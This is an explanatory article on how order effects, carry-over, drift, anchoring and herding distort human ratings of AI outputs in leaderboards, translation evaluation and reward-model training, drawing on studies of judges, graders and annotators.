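# Order effects and herding when people rate AI outputs in sequence

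## How do people judge model outputs, and where can order enter?

Order effects and herding can make a person's judgment of an AI model's output depend on something other than the output. A *rater* is anyone who scores, compares or labels outputs, whether for pay, as a volunteer or as an expert. An *order effect* is any change in a rater's judgment caused by when or where an item appears. For example, a rater may favour an answer because it appeared on the left of the screen, or mark it down because an excellent one came just before it. *Herding* occurs when raters see other people's judgments and move towards them. Most raters judge dozens of outputs in a row, and developers then treat the results as measurements of the models.

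### What the judgments are for

Some of this measuring is plain evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems each year. Automatic metrics narrow the field to about 18 systems per language pair, and bilingual raters then rank those. One system came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but the raters placed it considerably lower. People also judge larger pieces of work. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), evaluators compared an AI agent's finished freelance project with the version a human professional had delivered, and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

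Public leaderboards rank models by human votes. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Constantin (2026) says in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses it.

Human judgments also go into training through reward models, which learn from raters' judgments to predict human preference. Developers use a reward model to score a language model's answers, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A small group of raters can therefore have a lot of influence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Any habit those contractors shared, such as leaning towards whichever answer they read last, could have passed into the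 reward model and then into InstructGPT.

### Scores, comparisons and rankings

In the simplest task, a rater scores one output. At WMT, the rater reads a source text and a translation, marks the errors as minor or major, and gives each segment, usually a paragraph, a score from 0 to 100. Scores are easy to average, but two raters who think a translation is equally good may score it differently, one giving it 70 and the other 55.

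A *pairwise comparison* avoids that problem, since the rater only says which of two outputs is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a large and mixed crowd is hard to hold to one grading standard. Arena lets raters choose "tie" or "both are bad". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered no tie, only an option for pairs in which neither answer was valid, so that raters would look harder at small differences. Comparisons can also reveal preferences that a coarse score misses. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, when two answers had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, raters still had a consistent preference between them in 45.5% of cases.

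InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the developers split each ranking into pairs. K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking yields many comparisons with little work, but the 36 are not independent, because each answer appears in eight of them. A rater who misjudges one answer can therefore spoil eight comparisons. This dependence caused a problem in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the developers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it learned the quirks of its training examples) after a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

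Mixed formats also exist. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed raters up to four translations side by side and asked for a separate score for each. One dataset in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) comes from people who only picked the best of four answers. Each pick settles three of the six possible pairs but leaves the order of the other three answers unknown.

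Whatever the format, raters work in batches. A session typically has 20 to 100 items, though some are shorter or longer. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalysed crowdsourced datasets that came in batches of 10, 20 and 100 items. WMT's organisers designed their tasks to last about an hour. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech synthesisers for Indian languages, each rater listened to two recordings for each of 150 sentences.

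### One rater, twenty items

Suppose a rater opens a batch of 20 items, each a question with two answers side by side. She scores each answer from 0 to 100 and then says which is better. Order can affect her judgments in three ways: within a comparison, between consecutive items, and through earlier judgments she sees on screen.

A *position effect* is a preference for an answer because it comes first or second, or stands left or right, within one comparison. Item 1, for example, asks how to get limescale out of a kettle, and both answers recommend vinegar. The rater reads the left-hand answer first, so the same advice may sound stale in the right-hand one. She could instead favor the right-hand answer because it is fresher in her mind when she chooses.

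At item 6, both answers invent a train timetable, and the rater gives them 15 and 20. The answers to item 7 are middling, and she would have given the better one 60 if she had seen the item on its own. After two very low scores, she may give it 52, or she may be so relieved to read something sensible that she gives it 68. Either result is *carry-over*, the influence of the previous item, or of the rating she gave it, on the next rating. Carry-over is called *assimilation* when it pulls the next rating towards the previous one (the 52) and *contrast* when it pushes the next rating away (the 68). Both can occur in the same batch and partly cancel out, so a small average effect does not prove that each rating was unaffected by the item before it.

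By item 18, the rater may have become stricter or may be reading only the opening lines of each answer. Such a gradual change in a rater's standard or care, over a session or a whole project, is called *drift*. It is an order effect, like position effects and carry-over, because she would have judged the same answer differently at item 2.

Item 19 comes with a note that an AI judge has already given the left answer 85 and the right answer 60. If the rater's own scores are closer to those numbers than her reading of the answers would justify, that is *anchoring*, a judgment that stays too close to a number or label seen beforehand. Real projects deliberately show people a model's judgments first to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied crowdworkers who received a language model's suggested labels along with the text they had to label.

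The note could also show what other people thought, which would make herding possible. Herding can also happen outside rating projects. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments. People wrote the comments, but developers use the preferences to train reward models, and Reddit voters can usually see a comment's current score before they vote. In the extreme case, a sequence of voters reaches an *information cascade*, where following earlier choices is rational whatever one's own evidence, so later choices add no information. Herding can also occur without a cascade, as when a tired rater copies the majority even though she has good reasons to disagree.

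An earlier judgment on the screen can also be the rater's own. When she chooses the better answer to item 20, the scores of 70 and 65 she has just typed are still in front of her, and choosing the answer she scored 65 would look inconsistent. Raters in Wang and colleagues' project scored the answers first and then chose between them. The speech comparison reversed this order. Raters made an overall choice, the interface locked it, and then six detailed questions appeared. This keeps the detailed questions from influencing the overall choice, but the overall choice can now influence the detailed answers.

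Studies can guard against some of these influences. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), raters saw neither automated scores nor one another's judgments, and the study randomly assigned the responses in each pair to positions A and B. Neither precaution addresses carry-over from one pair to the next.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

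Raters are inconsistent even when nothing on the screen biases them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68% of the time. Much of this inconsistency is probably *random error*, which is equally likely to favor either response, so adding raters reduces it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single rater agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, while the most common label among three raters matched the researchers' choice on 77%.

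*Systematic error* pushes every rating of an output in the same direction, and more raters do not help. To see the difference, write the score that rater r gives to output i as

$$y_{ri} = q_i + s_{ri} + e_{ri}$$

where $q_i$ is the score the output would get if order had no influence, $s_{ri}$ is the shift due to order, and $e_{ri}$ is random error. Suppose that the random error has a standard deviation of 12 points. The average over n independent raters then has a random error of $12/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 3 points for 16 raters.

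If all 16 raters see the batch in the same order, with output i directly after a dreadful one, and assimilation lowers each of its ratings by 4 points, its average is 4 points too low. With 16,000 raters it would still be 4 points too low. If we instead shuffle the batch separately for each rater, output i follows a dreadful answer for some and a superb one for others. The shift is then sometimes down and sometimes up, so its average shrinks along with the rest of the noise as we add raters. The raters are equally suggestible in both cases, but the shared order turns their suggestibility into a systematic error.

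Mathur and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing projects normally shuffled the items once, when they built a batch, and then gave every rater the same sequence. In the translation ratings they examined, outputs scored higher after a good translation than after a bad one, and averaging 15 raters' scores still left two thirds of the gap found with a single rater. They argue that giving each rater a separate order turns sequence effects into "independent noise sources, rather than a systematic bias".

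A fixed sequence distorts the scores of individual outputs, but a system's mean score over hundreds of outputs can still be accurate if they follow good and bad outputs about equally often. Mathur and colleagues expected this to hold in their translation data, where the order of systems was random. The distorted individual scores are still a problem for anyone who uses them to train an automatic metric.

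Sides and time slots work the same way. If model A always appears on the left and raters tend to favour the left, every vote is biased towards A. If A's outputs all come at the end of the session, drift affects only A's ratings. *Counterbalancing* means arranging the orders so that every system appears equally often in every position, which makes these biases offset each other. Assigning positions at random has nearly the same effect when there are many votes.

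Visible votes are harder to deal with. The $\sqrt{n}$ in the calculation above depends on raters making independent errors. When raters can see each other's verdicts, one rater can repeat another's mistake, and shuffling the items does not restore that independence.

### From votes to Elo points

Pairwise votes need one more step before they become a ranking, because a win over a strong opponent should count for more than a win over a weak one. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns pairwise results into one strength score for each competitor. If $b_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of models i and j, then

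$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(b_i - b_j))}$$

If i and j have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. The difference $b_i - b_j$ is the natural logarithm of the odds that i wins. To fit the model, a computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows Arena's convention of counting a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences between strengths affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every strength changes none of them.

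Leaderboards usually print these strengths as *Elo points*, a scale borrowed from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The conversion, in the form that *ArtifactArena* (2026) gives, is

$$R_i = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, b_i \approx 1000 + 173.7\, b_i$$

The 1000 is arbitrary, and some leaderboards use 1500. The name "Elo" can mislead because it also refers to a particular method of calculating ratings. Arena used to report scores from that method but switched to Bradley-Terry strengths, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation.

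A model that wins 60% of its votes against a rival has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and 0.405 × 173.7 gives a lead of about 70 Elo points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, the figure that *RSI Arena* (2026) quotes for its own ratings, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Near a 50% win rate, each additional percentage point adds about 7 Elo points.

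Reward models trained on comparisons use the same formula, with the reward for an answer in place of $b_i$. The difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. In both uses, the basic formula has no term for the side an answer appeared on, the item before it, or the votes already on the screen. A vote that an answer won because it was on the left therefore raises its estimated strength as much as a vote it won by being better. If order adds one percentage point to a model's win rate in an otherwise even contest, the model gains about 7 rating points.

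## Why would one output change the rating of the next?

In the example above, two dreadful answers could change the rater's next score from 60 to either 52 or 68. Psychologists have more than one explanation for each change. The explanations differ on which outputs are affected most, whether the effect wears off, and whether a rater who shifts her standard is making a mistake.

### Starting from the last score

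Anchoring would produce the 52. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in 1974: a person estimating something uncertain starts from a number she already has in mind and adjusts it, but tends to stop too early. A rater always has such a number, the score she has just given. Suppose she moves only 80% of the way from that score to the one she would otherwise have chosen:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + 0.8\,(q_t - y_{t-1})$$

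Here $y_{t-1}$ is her last score, $q_t$ is the score the new output would get on its own, and $y_t$ is the score she gives. Her last score was 20, so if $q_t$ = 60, she gives the new output 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

Anchoring on the last score always produces assimilation, meaning that it pulls the next rating toward that score, regardless of the quality of the answer that received it. If the rater had generously scored the invented timetable 40, she would have given the next answer 56, even though the timetable was just as bad. Researchers could test this by having raters read some outputs without scoring them. If anchoring on the last score is the whole explanation, the unscored outputs should not affect the next rating.

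Some authors use "anchoring" more loosely. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of crowd workers judging whether products are relevant to the search "paella pan". If the first few products have nothing to do with kitchens, workers may accept an ordinary saucepan that they would have rejected after a run of real paella pans. The paper lists this under anchoring, although it is a contrast effect.

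### Looking for similarities or differences

Assimilation and contrast may also come from a single process. In the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model, a judge compares each performance with the previous one. She quickly forms an impression that the two are alike or unlike, then looks for evidence that fits it. Her judgment moves towards the previous judgment if she looks for similarities and away from it if she looks for differences.

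Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympic Games tended to score higher when the previous routine was good than when it was poor. They then ran experiments that varied how similar two athletes seemed, for example by giving them the same nationality or different ones. The direction of the effect depended on this perceived similarity.

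Experiments on exam grading give similar evidence. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, Haar (2004) asked participants to grade two students in a row, the first of whom was either good or bad. Beforehand, a seemingly unrelated task had primed participants to notice either similarities or differences. Assimilation was more likely when they focused on similarities, and contrast when they focused on differences, though assimilation was stronger overall. In later experiments, participants questioned simulated students themselves and asked harder questions of those they expected to do well. So a comparison can change the evidence a judge collects as well as the grade she gives. A rater who has just caught an invented timetable might check the next answer's facts more closely and find errors she would otherwise have missed.

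The evidence from real competitions is much weaker. The order of gymnasts in 2004 was not random, so even fair judges would give neighbouring gymnasts similar scores if coaches sent out athletes of similar ability one after another. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2020) avoided this problem by using finals from 2009 to 2017, in which organisers drew lots for the order. Across 1,254 routines, a previous score one standard deviation higher was associated with a change of −0.013 standard deviations in the next score (standard error 0.028). This is a fairly precise null result, though it is still consistent with assimilation of about 0.04 standard deviations.

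Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, expected assimilation, where a score is pulled toward the one before it, because synchronized divers look so alike. Each judge's successive scores correlated positively over whole competitions. But later dives are harder and score lower, and this trend alone makes neighboring scores similar. Within single rounds, six of the eight events showed negative correlations, from −0.19 to −0.36, and the other two showed no correlation.

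Kramer read these as contrast, but part of the pattern could arise without bias. Each round had only eight dives, and when eight scores are in random order, the expected correlation between neighbours is about −1/7 (−0.14), because if one score is above the round's average, the other seven must average slightly below it. The organisers also drew the order only once per event, so if strong and weak pairs happened to alternate, they did so in every round.

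Kramer suggests that judging synchronization may have led the judges to look for differences. That may be right, but an explanation that can account for an effect in either direction after the fact is testable only when the experimenter sets the similarity in advance.

### Expecting the run to end

The 68 could come from the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. If the rater thinks half of all answers are good, two bad ones may convince her that a good one is due. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, model this as imagining that cases are drawn from a small urn and not put back. If the urn holds ten answers, five of them good, she thinks the chance of a good answer is 5/9, or 56%, after one bad draw and 5/8, or 63%, after two. If the answers are independent, the chance stays at 50%.

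The rater still reads the answer, and her decision combines what she expected with what she sees, so the gambler's fallacy should matter most in borderline cases. Chen and colleagues tested this with baseball umpires, using camera records of where each pitch crossed the plate. For pitches in the same location, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called one on the previous pitch. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones. US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case.

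The third group was loan officers in India, who reviewed six old applications per session in random order. Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* reports that when officers earned the same for approving any loan, good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve one if they had approved the one before. Paying them for accuracy made the effect much smaller.

One objection to the loan data is that most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so an officer who noticed this would be right to expect a bad loan after a good one. Chen and colleagues reply that the experimenters had told officers the files were a random selection, and that officers paid for accuracy, who had the most reason to exploit the pattern, alternated least. The same issue can arise with model outputs. In the translation batches that Mathur and colleagues studied, every 100 items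 included ten human reference translations and ten deliberately damaged translations. A rater who had worked out this mix could reasonably expect a change in quality after a run of similar items.

Another explanation for the 68 is that a middling answer looks good beside a dreadful one. Under the gambler's fallacy, the rater expects something better before she sees item 7. If she is comparing the two answers directly, she adjusts her rating only after seeing both. Chen and colleagues call the two explanations "observationally equivalent" when the data contain only the decisions.

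Researchers have tried to separate comparison with the previous case from the gambler's fallacy, the expectation that a yes will be followed by a no. If comparison drives the effect, a superb previous case should hurt the next one more than a case that barely passed, even though the judge approved both. For asylum judges and loan officers, the previous decision predicted the next one, but the previous case's measured quality did not reliably improve the prediction. That favours a simple gambler's fallacy. However, the quality measures were imperfect, and in a richer version of the fallacy people react more strongly when they are surer of the last verdict, which predicts the same pattern as comparison. Umpires were also slightly more likely to reverse themselves after an obvious strike. These data don't settle the question, but a rating study could do so simply by asking raters to predict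 the next score before they see the output.

Chen and colleagues had stronger evidence against self-imposed quotas. If a judge wanted to approve a certain share of cases, only the number of recent approvals should affect the next decision. For judges and umpires, the latest decision still had an effect when that number was held fixed, although the smaller loan dataset did not show this.

### Working out what a score means

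A rater starting her first batch does not yet know what kind of output deserves a 60, so the easiest guide is the previous output. She may also avoid the top of the scale in case a better output comes later. In *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (Journal of Young Investigators, 2017), the gymnastics coach Don Peters says the first athlete struggles to get a high score because judges hold points back for later ones. In the randomised finals, women's scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations with each later place in the order, but men's did not. Joustra and colleagues note that judges have more discretion over women's routines because these get marks for artistry, but also that later gymnasts know what score they need and may perform better.

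This process is called *calibration*. Any carry-over it causes should be strongest at the start and fade as raters become familiar with the scale. Mathur and colleagues saw this fading among their more careful workers.

Even a settled scale depends on what the rater has seen. Bless and Schwarz (2010) distinguish theories in which context changes the standard of comparison from theories in which it changes the mental picture of the thing itself. The most exact theory of a changing standard is *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed from the 1960s on. It treats a rating as a compromise between two habits. One is to spread the scale evenly between the worst and the best item. The other is to use every part of the scale equally often, so that a rating reflects an item's rank. In symbols,

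$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

$$R_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad F_i = \frac{r_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

where $s_i$ is the item's quality as the rater perceives it, $r_i$ is its rank counted from the bottom, and N is the number of items. The weight w says how much the range counts, and Pollock, in *theories of contextual judgement*, puts it at about 0.5.

In a batch with outputs of quality 10, 20, 30 and 90, an output of quality 50 lies halfway between the worst and the best, so R = (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. It ranks fourth from the bottom of five, so F = 3/4. With w = 0.5, J = 0.625, or 62.5 out of 100. If the other outputs are instead of quality 10, 70, 80 and 90, R is still 0.5, but the same output ranks second from the bottom, so F = 1/4 and its rating falls to 37.5. Shuffling the batch would not close this gap of 25 points, because the gap comes from the quality of the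 other outputs and not from their order.

Order matters because the rater compares each output with those she has already seen. If she sees 10, 20 and 30 before the 50, the 50 is the best output so far and the formula gives it 100. If she sees 90, 80 and 70 first, it is the worst and gets 0. Real raters also remember outputs from before the batch, so their scores would swing less. Once she has fifty outputs in mind, whether the latest one was better or worse changes a middling output's score by only about one point. The theory therefore predicts contrast with the whole set of remembered outputs, and no special effect from the most recent one.

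Psychologists have tested the theory on lifted weights, the sweetness of lemonade, and tasks closer to grading. Participants in Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) rated hypothetical students from their exam scores, and the spread of scores varied between conditions. Most such studies gave each person a single context. In *Range-frequency models of within-subjects contextual effects*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2025) instead gave each person several contexts, asking how satisfied they would be with a salary given what others earned for the same work. This is closer to what a rater does when finishing one batch and opening another.

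### Getting tired

Ratings can change over a sequence without any particular item causing the change. Raters may *satisfice*, or settle for a good enough answer without weighing all the options. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as a possible reason why people who labelled batches of 50 tweets flagged fewer as hateful or offensive towards the end. The study used five versions of the task, with different layouts and question orders but the same workload. The differences between versions did not fit an influence of earlier questions or tweets, so fatigue or boredom is a plausible explanation. However, everyone who labelled a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the researchers could not test the explanations against each other.

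Tiredness mainly causes drift. It can look like assimilation too, if a bored rater keeps clicking near her last score.

### When the criteria change

People who grade model outputs also change their minds about what they are grading for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) followed nine practitioners as they built automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Their criteria changed as they gave outputs a thumbs up or down, which the study calls *criteria drift*.

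Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of failure, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", a question that came up only after the model had produced both forms. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. One participant resisted changing criteria, and twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

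The study observed nine experts in sessions of about an hour, so it cannot show how common this is, and it did not vary the order of the outputs. Still, the hashtag case looks like learning, because the rater discovered that the original instruction was ambiguous and could then write a better one. The proper-noun case is harder to classify. The two participants may have realised that one stray entry does little harm, or they may have seen so many flawed outputs that a slightly flawed one began to look normal, as range-frequency theory would predict.

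Giving two groups the same outputs in opposite orders can help show whether raters are learning about the task or adapting to the model. If both groups end up with the same criteria, and both apply them when they regrade their early items, they have learned something about the task. If the group that started with a weak model's outputs stays more lenient, its standard has adapted to that model. *Who Validates the Validators?* gives reason to expect some adaptation. It reports that participants adjusted their criteria to the behaviour of the model under test, and suggests that more time probably wouldn't have settled those criteria. Even when a rater learns, her earlier ratings stay the same unless she goes back and revises them. She would then judge the same output by different criteria at item 3 and item 30, so the dataset would contain an order effect.

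### Telling the mechanisms apart

A correlation between successive ratings rarely identifies a cause. A positive correlation could come from anchoring, a focus on similarities, or a bored rater repeating the same rating, but also from neighbouring outputs that really are alike. A pass rate could fall because raters get tired or because their criteria become stricter. The observations in the last column would better distinguish these explanations.

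| Mechanism | Sign of the carry-over | Course over a session | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the last score | Assimilation | Weaker as raters gain experience | Outputs that raters read but do not score have no influence |
| Focus on similarities or differences | Assimilation if neighbours seem alike, contrast if they do not | No fixed trend | The sign flips when an experimenter changes how alike neighbours seem |
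| Gambler's fallacy | Contrast | Stronger after a run of similar verdicts | Raters predict a reversal before they see the next output |
| Direct comparison with the last output | Contrast | No fixed trend | The last output's quality matters even when its verdict is the same, and predictions made beforehand do not shift |
| Calibration of a new scale | Usually assimilation, with cautious early scores | Strong at first, then fading | The effect returns when the scale changes and shrinks after practice items |
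| Range-frequency judgment | Contrast with the whole set | Each single item matters less as the set grows | Ratings change with the rest of the batch while the previous item stays the same |
| Fatigue or satisficing | None, or assimilation if raters repeat scores | Grows, and eases after a break | Reading time and accuracy on check items fall together |
| Criteria drift | No fixed sign | Sudden shifts after new kinds of failure | Raters can state the new rule and apply it when they regrade early items |

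## How much do ratings shift with the previous item and with time?

The previous item usually changes a careful rater's score only slightly. When people score machine translations from 0 to 100, raising the previous score by 10 points raises the next one by about 0.3 points. The effect is several times larger among careless raters. Most measurements of this effect, and of how ratings drift over time, come from older annotation projects, student grading and web search, because few researchers have studied either among people who rate language models' answers.

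### Carry-over in translation scores

Mathur and colleagues measured carry-over with a *lagged regression*, a formula that predicts each rating from the one before it:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 y_{t-1} + \beta_2 g_t + \eta_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a rater's score for item t, $y_{t-1}$ is her score for the previous item, $g_t$ is the best available estimate of the item's true quality, and $\eta_t$ is random error. If the previous score has no influence, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive $\beta_1$ means assimilation and a negative one means contrast. Including $g_t$ controls for quality, so that high scores for two good translations in a row aren't mistaken for carry-over. The anchored rater in the previous section, who moved only 80% of the way from her last score to the right one, fits this formula with $\beta_1$ = 0.2 and $\beta_2$ = 0.8.

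The translations were English versions of Spanish news, produced by systems from 2013 and split into 12 batches of 100. At least 15 crowd workers scored each batch. Hidden check items separated the workers into three groups. Good workers reliably scored deliberately damaged translations below the undamaged versions, moderate workers did so less reliably, and the organisers rejected workers whose scores were clearly bad. There were no expert scores for these translations, so the average score from at least 15 good workers served as $g_t$.

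| Workers | $\beta_1$, whole batch | First third | Middle third | Last third | $\beta_2$ (weight of quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.030 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.741 |
| Moderate | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.661 |
| Rejected | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.225 | 0.256 |

The rejected workers' carry-over coefficient was close to the anchored rater's 0.2, but true quality affected their scores much less than hers. If her coefficient had been 0.030, she would have given the answer worth 60 a score of 58.8 instead of 52. Carry-over also shrank over the batch among good and moderate workers, as expected if they were still learning what the scale meant, but it did not shrink among the rejected workers.

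A coefficient can be positive even if no score influences the next. For example, a worker who is lenient for ten items and strict for the next ten will give neighbouring items similar scores. Mathur and colleagues controlled for position in the batch, but that removes only a steady trend. Some of the 0.192 may therefore come from fluctuations in workers' attention.

They also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed one with a score in the top third than when they followed one in the bottom third. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order.

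This gap is larger than the regression implies. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom thirds are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so a coefficient of 0.030 predicts a gap of only about 0.07. The likely reason is that $g_t$ is an average over people who saw the same order, so it includes any shift they shared, which is then counted as quality in the regression. The true carry-over among good workers is therefore probably larger than 0.030, though still far below the rejected workers' figure.

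### Contrast in yes/no tasks

The coefficients were negative in two tasks with yes/no answers. Workers decided whether a second sentence followed from the first in one task, and which of two events happened earlier in the other. Both sets had expert answers to use as $g_t$, and ten workers labelled each batch.

Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, the coefficient for having just used the same label was −0.169 log odds in the first task and −0.567 in event ordering. A worker who would otherwise give an item a certain label half the time would give it 46% of the time in the first task and 36% in event ordering if she had just used it. The shift of 14 percentage points in event ordering is large, bigger than the 8 points that Chen and colleagues found among Indian loan officers with no incentive to be accurate.

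The figures for all workers are less useful because some people clicked the same label throughout a batch, which hides any tendency to alternate. The paper is also inconsistent about the overall coefficient for event ordering, which is negative in the text but +0.198 in the table. Removing only the people who never changed their label gives coefficients of −0.192 and −0.511, close to the results for the more accurate workers.

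Either the gambler's fallacy or direct comparison could produce these negative coefficients. An annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described something like direct comparison. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator became more sensitive to objectivity and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might otherwise have received. Each annotator had a separate random order, so such shifts would have appeared as disagreement between annotators, not as a shared error.

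### Changes over a batch

A rater's standard can also shift slowly over many items, as distinct from carry-over between neighbouring ones. Beck and colleagues had 908 people label 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. With each successive tweet in a batch, the chance that an annotator labelled it hateful fell by 0.057 percentage points, and the chance of an offensive label fell by 0.090. By the fiftieth tweet, the declines total about 2.8 and 4.5 points, from starting rates of roughly 31% and 59%.

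Other design choices can have larger effects. An earlier experiment by the same group found that moving the two questions about a tweet onto separate screens changed the labelling rates by five to seven points. The decline over the batch was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of layout and label, though none showed a significant rise.

Beck and colleagues note that each batch had a fixed order and warn that a failure of randomisation could have produced the downward slopes. Their standard errors also match those from treating all 44,550 labels as independent, even though the 15 labels for each tweet share its content and position. If those labels correlate at 0.4, for example, the standard errors should be about 2.6 times as large. The slope for hate speech would then be about 1.5 standard errors from zero and the slope for offensive language about 2.2. The decline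 may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published significance levels suggest.

Student grading provides far more data. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) studied graders at a large US university who used Canvas, an online system that sorts students' work by surname. The main regression covers 4.4 million submissions and adjusts for students' other grades, background and subject. Compared with the first ten pieces of work a person graded, the next ten scored 0.05 standard deviations lower, and the 51st to 60th scored 0.21 lower.

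The decline was slightly steeper, 0.26 standard deviations, when graders worked in an order nearly unrelated to surnames, which suggests that it wasn't caused by students with late surnames doing weaker work. UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024) reports that, compared with random grading, students with early surnames gained about 0.3 points out of 100 under the default alphabetical order and those with late surnames lost about 0.3, and that the pattern reversed when graders started at Z. This reversal is the best evidence that grading order itself caused part of the difference.

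Pei and colleagues also found more negative comments and more regrade requests for work graded late, and they suspect fatigue. The regrade requests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers took each piece's place in the grading order from the last change to its grade. If a grader changed a mark after a student complained, that work was counted as graded at the end. This should not explain the lower scores, since successful complaints normally raise a grade.

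In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students graded projects presented in sessions of up to 12. The researchers expected top grades to go to the early projects, but the distribution of "Outstanding" and "Very Good" grades across positions did not differ significantly from that in shuffled orders (p = 0.23 and 0.26). A decline as gradual as the one on Canvas would have been hard to detect with so few projects in a session.

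### Changes over a project

Long projects add breaks, deadlines and changes of routine. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh on a version of kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected from random labels and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of them also used the same label for increasingly long runs, which could mean they were labelling without much thought.

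The students worked faster over time, but their speed does not explain the fall in agreement. The biggest gain in speed came before agreement dropped, and the students disagreed no more on tweets they labelled quickly than on others. Agreement was more closely related to how far apart in time they labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart.

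That gap may have causes other than standards drifting from day to day. Later batches had longer delays, but students were also busier because some of those batches fell near university deadlines. The students could not see one another's labels on the platform, but those who labeled the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and talking. In that case, the early agreement would be partly due to herding, and the later figure would be a fairer measure of how well they agreed.

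Showing annotators the same items again is a more direct way to detect drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of contrastive phrasing in research papers, including whether they found it annoying. Each saw 80 hidden repeats. One kept their original label for 61 and the other for 67. Few of the changes involved the "annoying" label, and those showed no clear shift in one direction.

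The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026, but stayed flat within each batch. If the annotator's standard changed, it changed between sessions, so a check for fatigue within a session would not have detected it.

### A scale that stretches to fit the set

Raters can also adjust their scores to the whole set of items. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) showed crowd workers circles one at a time and asked which tenth of the whole set each belonged to, from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest), without letting them change earlier answers. When 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order, the average scores for large and small circles were closer together at the start than at the end. Workers seem to have avoided extreme scores until they had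 seen more of the circles.

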